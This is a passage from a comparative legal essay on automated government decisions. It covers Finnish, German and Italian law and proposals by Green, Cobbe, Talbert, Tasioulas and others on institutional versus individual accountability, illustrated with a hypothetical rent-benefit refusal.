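German law has much weaker requirements than Finnish law for assigning responsibility. The general administrative procedure act allows an authority to leave the signature and name off an automated letter, and section 35a does not require it to name anyone responsible for the program. The authority is responsible for the decision, but a claimant seeking damages usually has to show that someone in public office breached a duty. That person may be hard to identify without a record like Finland's.

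### Italy: teachers posted by an algorithm

Italy's rules came out of a dispute over teaching jobs. After a school reform in 2015, the education ministry used software to assign teachers to permanent posts across the country. The software was meant to match teachers with vacancies according to their rankings and preferences. Some teachers received posts far from home, or at a school level they had not preferred, while colleagues ranked below them did better in a later round. The ministry did not explain how the software had reached these results.

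The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, found for the teachers in judgment 2270 of April 2019. It approved of using software for large, standardised procedures, but held that an algorithm which applies legal criteria is an administrative rule, even when it takes a mathematical form. The ministry therefore had to make the algorithm "knowable", meaning that people must be able to learn who wrote it, how they developed it, which data it uses and how it prioritises them. A judge must also be able to review the result in full, and the court accepted that this judge might be the first human to assess the program's decision.

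In its April ruling, the court held that people exercise discretion when they design the algorithm, and that the program should be left with none. Ferrari Zumbini's 2026 comparative study, *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, finds that discretion has also shifted from the individual case to the design stage in many countries. She argues that the traditional division between discretionary and non-discretionary decisions is no longer adequate, and proposes distinguishing human, automated and hybrid decisions instead. Finland already provides for a hybrid decision, in which an official assesses one element of a case before software completes it.

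A second dispute concerned teachers' transfers in 2016. The lower court had thought that software could not replace human judgement in such a procedure at all. In judgment 8472 of December 2019, the Council of State disagreed, and saw no reason in principle to confine algorithms to decisions without discretion. But the teachers won again, because the ministry had not made the workings of the procedure knowable. The court set three requirements:

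- The person affected must be able to know that an automated process exists and understand its logic. Suppliers cannot rely on commercial secrecy to prevent this.
- The algorithm must not be the only basis of the decision. A human must be able to check, confirm or reject the result.
- The authority must prevent discrimination, including by correcting inaccurate data.

The court also attributed the decision to the authority that held the legal power to make it, which must be able to verify the program's logic and results. This prevents a ministry from blaming its supplier or its software, but it does not identify the official who should have done the verifying. The requirement of human involvement also does not specify how much checking is enough, so an authority could try to meet it by having an official just click to approve, which the requirement was presumably meant to prevent.

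Italian legislation has since adopted parts of this case law. The 2023 public procurement code applies the same three requirements to automated decisions about contracts. Law 132 of 2025, on artificial intelligence, requires authorities to make their use of AI traceable and its operation understandable. Under Article 14 of that law, AI may only support official decisions, and the person who takes the decision remains solely responsible for it.

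That last rule is in tension with the 2019 judgments. It strengthens the official's authority to reject a recommendation but does less to establish the responsibility of the people who chose the system. The law also concerns AI, so a program that only executes human-written rules, as the ministry's apparently did, would remain under the court's principles. An Italian official could then be solely responsible for relying on a learned model she cannot inspect, while an authority is responsible for a simpler program whose rules anyone could check.

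### What each approach gives up

Responsibility is clearest under Finnish law, and the rent claimant can have a human review the decision for free, but she may be refused before anyone has looked at her file. Germany's general rule requires human involvement where the law gives the authority a choice, but allows software to make other decisions that may need just as much judgement. Italian law gives the claimant good grounds to demand an explanation, though the teachers had to wait about three years for a court to uphold their demand.

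Courts elsewhere have strengthened the right to an explanation. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court held that the non-profit Civio could have the source code of BOSCO, a program that determines who qualifies for a welfare subsidy. France has treated the source code of administrative algorithms as a public document since 2016. Ferrari Zumbini cautions that disclosure alone may overwhelm people with technical material. Even though Civio may be able to find a wrong condition in the code, a claimant still needs someone to tell her which condition led to her refusal.

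### Could any of these laws admit machine learning?

In Finland, even a model that an agency freezes before use seems to fail the statutory definition, because it derives its rules from past cases. The position of a simple regression is less clear, because a person could read its weights, approve them and publish them as a rule. But the Act also requires the rules to rest on the applicable law, and weights that describe how earlier cases turned out do not come from the statute. The justice ministry's *Tekoälyn hyödyntäminen hallintomenettelyssä* (2025) describes the prevailing interpretation slightly differently, as excluding AI systems that operate more or less autonomously, so a frozen regression might not be excluded.

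France's Constitutional Council set a narrower limit in 2018. It held that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. A model whose rules stay fixed while it is in use would not breach this limit.

Germany's section 35a refers only to "automatic" means, so its wording does not exclude machine learning. But a decision without discretion or a margin of assessment has one legally correct answer, and a model that is right 97 times in 100 will issue three unlawful decisions. Machine learning would be better suited to a supporting task, such as reading the figures on a payslip, if the authority could detect its mistakes before they affected anyone.

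The Italian judgment of April 2019 mentioned learning systems and called for the authority to test and update constantly. Law 132 now allows AI to support a human decision. Of the three countries, Italy has the clearest legal basis for using machine learning, but it depends on officials being able to judge the recommendations, which the Los Angeles caseworkers did badly.

Finland may reconsider its exclusion of AI from automated official decisions. The government has promised in its programme to allow such decisions, and in December 2025 the justice ministry began studying what this would require. The study runs to the end of 2027, with an interim report due by the end of 2026. An earlier government project had found few concrete requests from authorities to use AI in decisions. A bill on digital services, Finlands regering's *RP 106/2026 rd* (2026), would encourage authorities to use AI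 to give advice. They would have to make sure beforehand that the advice was lawful and keep monitoring it. The government wants the law to take effect on 1 January 2027 or as soon as possible afterwards.

Using machine learning to make the decisions themselves would be a larger change, because Finland's system of responsibility depends on someone checking the rules against the law. With a learned model, that person could test how often the results were wrong and for whom, but could not certify each rule. The official would have to answer for accepting a certain error rate, and Parliament would have to decide whether that satisfies section 118.

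## Proposals to hold the institution accountable instead of the approving official

Finland's rules about who is accountable for a program stop applying when an official approves each result. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that governments should stop treating the approving official as their main safeguard, and that an agency should have to justify an algorithm in public before using it. He calls this institutional oversight. It covers whether and how an agency may use a system at all, whereas an approving official checks one output at a time.

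### What the policies ask of the human

Green collected 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms. They comprised 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American risk scores used in criminal courts and in Allegheny County's child-protection service. He sorted them by what they chiefly require:

- Twenty, all of them laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, often on the model of Article 22 of the GDPR. Twelve expressly let the person ask for human intervention afterwards.
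- Fourteen stress that a human keeps discretion. Canada's directive on automated decisions, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when the likely impact is high.
- Seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that the official must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the output. Green found his documents through searches and earlier literature, and ten of them concern two kinds of tool, so his counts show the main approaches more reliably than how common each one is.

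American rules have since moved partly towards institutional oversight. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which supervises federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21, telling them to "accelerate the Federal use of AI". For uses with a high impact on people, the memorandum requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, training, human oversight and a way to appeal. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites a federal inventory, updated in April 2026, that listed 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact. Agencies carry out the impact assessments themselves, and no elected body has to approve the results.

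Spatola describes similar frameworks in Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana, which include inventories of systems, impact assessments, central governance bodies and duties of human review. The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence also relies on keeping a human in the loop, and critics consider it too aspirational and weak on accountability. Spatola objects that officials ask whether an agency disclosed and assessed its system and whether a human can intervene, but not whether the reviewer is in a position to scrutinise anything. In 2022, Green knew of no policy that required agencies to test before deployment how well people and an algorithm work together, or to get public approval. Spatola's description of the newer rules mentions neither requirement.

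### Why Green distrusts approval

Green first argues that people cannot do what these policies require of them. Bans on "solely" automated decisions, like Article 22, can be avoided through nominal human involvement, and a right to request human review afterwards puts the burden on someone the decision has already harmed. Human discretion also often makes results worse. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Police in London, by contrast, trusted live facial recognition too much, judging its matches to be correct at three times the true rate.

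Green argues that the policies requiring "meaningful" involvement work little better. Training reduces automation bias without removing it. Even people who do not defer to an algorithm tend to give more weight to whatever it measures. In simulated sentencing and bail decisions, judges, law students and members of the public paid more attention to risk after seeing a risk score. Green attributes much of the problem to how agencies use these tools. They buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to notice its errors, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

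This evidence does not uniformly support Green's conclusion. He acknowledges that Allegheny's screeners overrode many errors, and later experiments have had mixed results. But his proposal does not depend on people always failing, because mixed results are enough reason to make each agency test its own officials.

Green also objects that the presence of an official makes a poor tool look acceptable. In *State v Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and a court has no reason to use one that may not change any.

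Approval also shifts blame onto the officials who use the system. Detroit police arrested a man based on a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the operators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer, who had become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. The officers were partly to blame because they could have investigated properly, but disciplining them did not address the leaders' decision to use the system.

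Better training would not meet all of Green's objections. If officials caught every error made by a system that surveils a whole neighbourhood, the surveillance would be accurate, and its opponents would find it harder to argue that the police should not be doing it.

### Justification first, then approval

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants to use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions would first have to justify the use in writing. Some uses would be banned, and Green suggests police facial recognition and predictive policing as candidates. For the rest, the agency would have to consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, with stronger proof required when the stakes are higher. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests on the task in question, predicts something that can be measured properly, and is open to inspection.

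| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm less trustworthy | Humans decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit | Humans decide without the algorithm |
| Algorithm more trustworthy | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | Humans decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency must also show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests laboratory experiments with ordinary people, which are quick and cheap, followed by experiments with the staff who would use the system. The agency would keep monitoring the system after launch, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

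The agency would then publish its justification and could not use the system until the public or an elected body had approved it. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts. Since 2018, city departments there have needed the council's permission to use surveillance technology, and they must first explain its purpose and effects at a public meeting. For state and federal agencies, he would adapt notice-and-comment, the American procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and responds to them in its final version.

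Robodebt would have had trouble passing the first stage, because anyone who compared averaged incomes with real payslips, even for a few hundred people, would have found the fault. But Green's questions do not expressly include whether the method is lawful, which a Robodebt assessor would also have needed to ask. Approval by elected politicians is a weaker protection, since a Cabinet committee approved Robodebt based on a paper that did not mention averaging. Publication might have helped more, because welfare lawyers would have seen what the department planned. Australia's aged-care Rules show another limit, since they went before a parliamentary committee without the regression equations.

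The procedure would also be slow. According to Caputo, a recent revision of the American air-quality standard for fine particles changed one number but took three years and drew 700,000 comments. Agencies could hardly do this for all 3,611 systems, and Green would require it only above a certain level of risk. Software also changes after approval. Caputo proposes a "material-model-change trigger", a rule stating which updates amount to amending the policy the system applies and so require a new public process.

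### Records that let a court see the whole process

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) calls for records of what an agency does, from commissioning a system to dealing with its consequences, whereas a justification describes what the agency intends to do. The idea comes from English administrative law, which treats decision-making as a process that starts before the decision is made. The paper defines a system as reviewable if the people running it record enough about the organisation and the technology at each stage for someone else to examine both individual decisions and the whole process.

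Much research on accountability focuses on explaining how a model reaches its result. Cobbe and colleagues think this often misses the cause of a problem, which may be a bad design assumption or a model used for the wrong purpose. Explanations also leave the person affected to find the fault. In the rent case, an explanation might tell the claimant that a savings account led to the refusal. A reviewer would want to know who decided to match bank records by surname, what tests the department ran, and how many similar complaints it had received.

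They identify "unwitting opacity", which arises when staff do not record a fact because they do not realise it will matter later. The opposite mistake is to hand over so much material that nobody can find the relevant part. They therefore want records to suit the likely reader, since a court, an auditor and a claimant need different information. Good records do not settle what standard a judge should apply, and the agency writes most of them. But they allow a judge to examine more than the official's approval, and a department with no record of testing its system would struggle to claim that it had tested it.

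Software can also determine what the record leaves out. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) gives the example of eCAT, a program that American examiners must use to make the first decision on a disability claim. It leads them through the five steps prescribed by regulation and generates the explanation that judges later read. If the screens have no place for a lawful line of reasoning, the explanation will not contain it. A judge would see only that the examiner did not reason that way, and would have no reason to suspect the software.

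Immigration detention is a clearer case. Immigration and Customs Enforcement reconfigured its risk assessment software so that it could no longer recommend release, without issuing a formal rule on which the public could comment. Releases fell by half, according to a study Talbert cites. The British tagging tool had much the same defect, because it could not recommend an end to monitoring. Talbert's evidence on eCAT is weaker. The Social Security Administration altered that program to stop examiners from inadvertently relying on a particular vocational rule, which may simply have prevented a legal mistake.

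Talbert would treat software as a possible rule, needing public notice, when it meets all three of these conditions: officials are required to use it in decisions that affect protected interests such as benefits or liberty, it limits the lawful reasoning open to them, and its output becomes part of the record that courts review. Agencies would then have to disclose how the software restricts and orders officials' choices, but not its source code. This would cover changes made after launch, which a single approval under Green's scheme might miss.

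*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes the same shift of power. In Tang dynasty China, eunuchs who began as messengers came to control which reports reached the emperor first, and so which problems he treated as urgent, although he kept the formal power to decide. An official who signs a file that software has selected, summarised and drafted is in a similar position, and may exercise very little of the power her signature represents.

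### The case for a person on each decision

Green's evidence concerns how well people catch errors, but the best arguments for keeping a person involved in each decision do not depend on that person being more accurate than a machine.

One of them is individual justice, which *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) describes as the idea that people deserve to be treated as unique individuals and assessed case by case. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can serve it, because it means considering each case on its merits without generalising from earlier ones. More data would not solve this, because a model given 500 facts about a claimant compares her with a narrower group than a model given five, but its output still depends on what happened to other people. A fixed rule puts her in a category that somebody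 defined before she applied. Officials also generalise, often badly, but they can ask whether the generalisation fits the person in front of them.

Sales says a hearing may give the decision-maker useful information, but he also values what it means to the person who gets one, who is "being listened to by a fellow human being" able to acknowledge what they are going through. He objects that predictive models usually treat past behaviour as the best guide to the future, and so take no account of people's capacity to change. He wants humans to remain as "safety-valves" who can prevent unfair results in unusual cases, especially in welfare and social housing, where people's livelihoods are at stake.

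The most developed argument is in Tasioulas's *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, which considers replacing appeal judges with AI. He assumes only a modest version of the rule of law, in which rules are clear, public and stable and officials follow them, and sets equity and mercy aside. He still thinks it matters how a decision comes to match the law. A program that learned to tell wolves from huskies turned out to rely on snow in the picture, so it may have been right nearly every time for a reason unrelated to the animals. In his view, a legal decision needs reasons that both justify it under the law and caused it. A second program that wrote a plausible justification afterwards would not supply such reasons.

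Tasioulas goes further, arguing that a rule-based program might be able to give true and relevant reasons but could not, as a judge can, commit itself to applying the law or take responsibility for having done so. A litigant who loses may value this commitment and responsibility even if she is sure the judge was wrong, which suggests to Tasioulas that answerability is valuable even when it doesn't improve decisions. He leaves open how much accuracy a state should give up for it.

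His reasoning carries over fairly well to benefits officials, because they too apply law to particular people. But it requires the official to reach the result for her own reasons, which seldom happens when she is approving a recommendation. Binns's official must assess the individual, and Sales's must listen and be able to make an exception. An official who approves a rent refusal without opening the file does none of this. These arguments support human decisions, so a department that cites them to defend human approval has to show that its officials actually decide.

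Binns recognises that individual justice is in tension with consistency. Agencies may also apply human judgement unevenly. If only people who complain get an official's full attention, articulate and persistent people will get most of it.

### The case for consistent automation

Human judgement can vary widely from one official to another. Tasioulas cites a study of American asylum cases, allocated to judges at random, in which one judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent. Chance differences between their cases could not plausibly explain a gap that large, so the outcome may have depended more on which judge heard the case than on what the applicant said at the hearing.

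Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, sees automation as a way to achieve a long-standing aim of much administrative law, which is to stop officials from misusing the discretion that the legislature has lent them. A national programme may employ thousands of officials, and some will neglect the legislature's instructions or replace them with their own preferences, whereas responsibly designed and audited software will not. A learning algorithm also needs its goal stated mathematically, so legislators might have to say more precisely what they want.

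He also thinks opaque models can be compatible with a duty to give reasons. An official who penalises a food company for storing food at too high a temperature does not have to explain how a thermometer works, only that it is accurate. An agency could likewise explain what its model is for, what data it uses, and how its results compare with those of the existing process. The comparison is persuasive for measurements, because one thermometer can be checked against another, but less so for a judgement such as whether a person is of good character, which no instrument can check. This information also gives a claimant a reason to trust the system in general, but she wants to know why it refused her.

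Coglianese's argument depends on agencies using algorithms "responsibly", which includes auditing them. Officials in Arkansas could not have performed such audits on a program the state used for Medicaid, the American health scheme for people on low incomes. According to *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021), state officials admitted in court that they did not know how the program worked. They and their partners had missed the errors that the claimants found, and in many instances lacked the expertise to find them. A federal court ordered the state to stop using the program.

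In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) argues that government has become so complex that courts and the public struggle to understand it. He hopes newer AI can make up for their lack of expertise by helping them search huge records, translate technical material and find the assumptions behind a decision. Each system would have a dossier documenting its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. Judges would then defer to agencies that had audited their AI against set standards, which he calls "deference to audit". This extends an existing practice. He observes that judges who cannot assess an expert decision already check whether the agency gave reasons and considered the evidence.

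Niu found that between 2016 and 2024, countries with greater state capacity and digitalisation tended to have fewer publicly recorded AI failures. Niu suggests that capable bureaucracies may contain failures before anyone outside notices. These countries may instead have had fewer actual failures, and the data cannot show which explanation is right. A low number of recorded failures therefore may not mean that a system is safe. Caputo's tools would help to establish whether it is only if outsiders could use them on records that the agency had not selected.

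### A correct but harsh refusal

Suppose the savings in the rent case do belong to the claimant. They are £300 over the limit because she has put money aside for her brother's funeral next week. The statute allows the department to disregard savings in exceptional circumstances but does not require it to. The software has applied the limit correctly. A humane official would have waived the limit, but a court would uphold a refusal by an official who had considered the exception and decided against it.

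None of the writers discussed here defends an official who approves this refusal without reading it. They disagree about whether making an exception for one person is just or inconsistent, and about whether it is worth having someone answer for a decision when the result would be the same anyway.

The approach of Binns and Sales gives the claimant her best chance. A savings rule leaves out facts like the funeral, but an official who listened to her could use the exception. However, another claimant with the same £300 and the same funeral may meet a stricter official and get nothing. Written guidance on when to grant the exception would reduce this inconsistency, but the more exactly it specified the cases, the closer it would come to a rule that software could apply.

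Under Tasioulas's argument, she would be entitled to an answer but not necessarily to the money. If an official considers the funeral, refuses for reasons the statute allows and tells her so, she has everything answerability requires. If software granted the waiver, she could pay her rent, but nobody would have answered for the decision. Most claimants would surely prefer the money. This does not refute Tasioulas, who claims only that answerability has some value and has defended equity and mercy elsewhere. But it suggests that the humane waiver needs a different argument.

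Under Coglianese's approach, the best remedy would be a law exempting funeral savings for everybody. That would be fairer than relying on a kind official, though it would come too late for this claimant. The legislature has already provided an exception, so software that leaves it out applies the law less faithfully than a careful official would. Coglianese worries that an automated state would lack empathy, and he wants people to still be able to speak to a human who acknowledges their predicament. But if that human cannot grant the exception, the claimant will still owe the rent despite the sympathy, much like an older person in Australia whose assessor agrees that the funding is too low.

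Auditors following Caputo's proposal might pass the refusal as correct. Their audit would help the woman who was refused only if they also checked how often the department used the exception, or searched thousands of refusals for people in her situation. The records that Cobbe and colleagues want could reveal the same pattern. Under Talbert's more direct test, if officials must use the software and it has no button for exceptional circumstances, the department has in effect abolished an exception that the legislature created, and it should have told the public first.

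Under Green's scheme, much depends on how the department describes the decision. A reliable program could compare savings with a limit on its own, since this needs little discretion, but a human should decide what counts as exceptional. A department that wanted full automation would have an incentive to describe the whole claim as a calculation. Public review is meant to expose this, and it would work if someone taking part thought of exceptions such as funeral costs. Institutional oversight is therefore limited to cases that people can foresee, although the claim for individual justice is strongest in those they cannot.

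### Whether anyone is personally responsible

One objection to institutional accountability is that an institution cannot feel shame, and that taxpayers fund any compensation it pays. Tasioulas makes a subtler objection, in response to defenders of automation who argue that somebody always chose to deploy the system. He accepts that this matters, but argues that answering for a system to everyone it affects is a diffuse responsibility, whereas someone who makes a particular decision and stands behind it is responsible directly to the person concerned.

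Green says operators should keep some accountability, but less where the agency should not have been using the algorithm or could not reasonably have expected them to oversee it. An official who ignores bank statements in front of her is at fault under any scheme. But if she had only two minutes and no access to the statements, she is not at fault, and naming her as the decision-maker gives the claimant an accountable person in name only.

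The written justification Green proposes could make leaders personally responsible, but only if particular people have to sign it, and he does not say that they must. Finland's compulsory records of who is responsible for what show how this could work. A signature would also address a problem with Green's second stage, in which the agency's head can blame the council once it has approved a system. The council should answer for its decision to approve the system, and the signatory should answer for whether the justification was true and complete.

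None of this gives the rent claimant someone who answers for the decision to refuse her. For that, the department would need an official who can reopen the case, hear about the funeral, use the exception and give their own reasons for the result. Since this official would not have to approve every file, they could spend an hour on one. The department could also send the official a random sample of refusals, so that the reviews don't help only those who complain. Claimants who neither complained nor were sampled would still have no individual answer, which is a real loss on Tasioulas's view, though an official who approved their refusals unread would not have given them one either.
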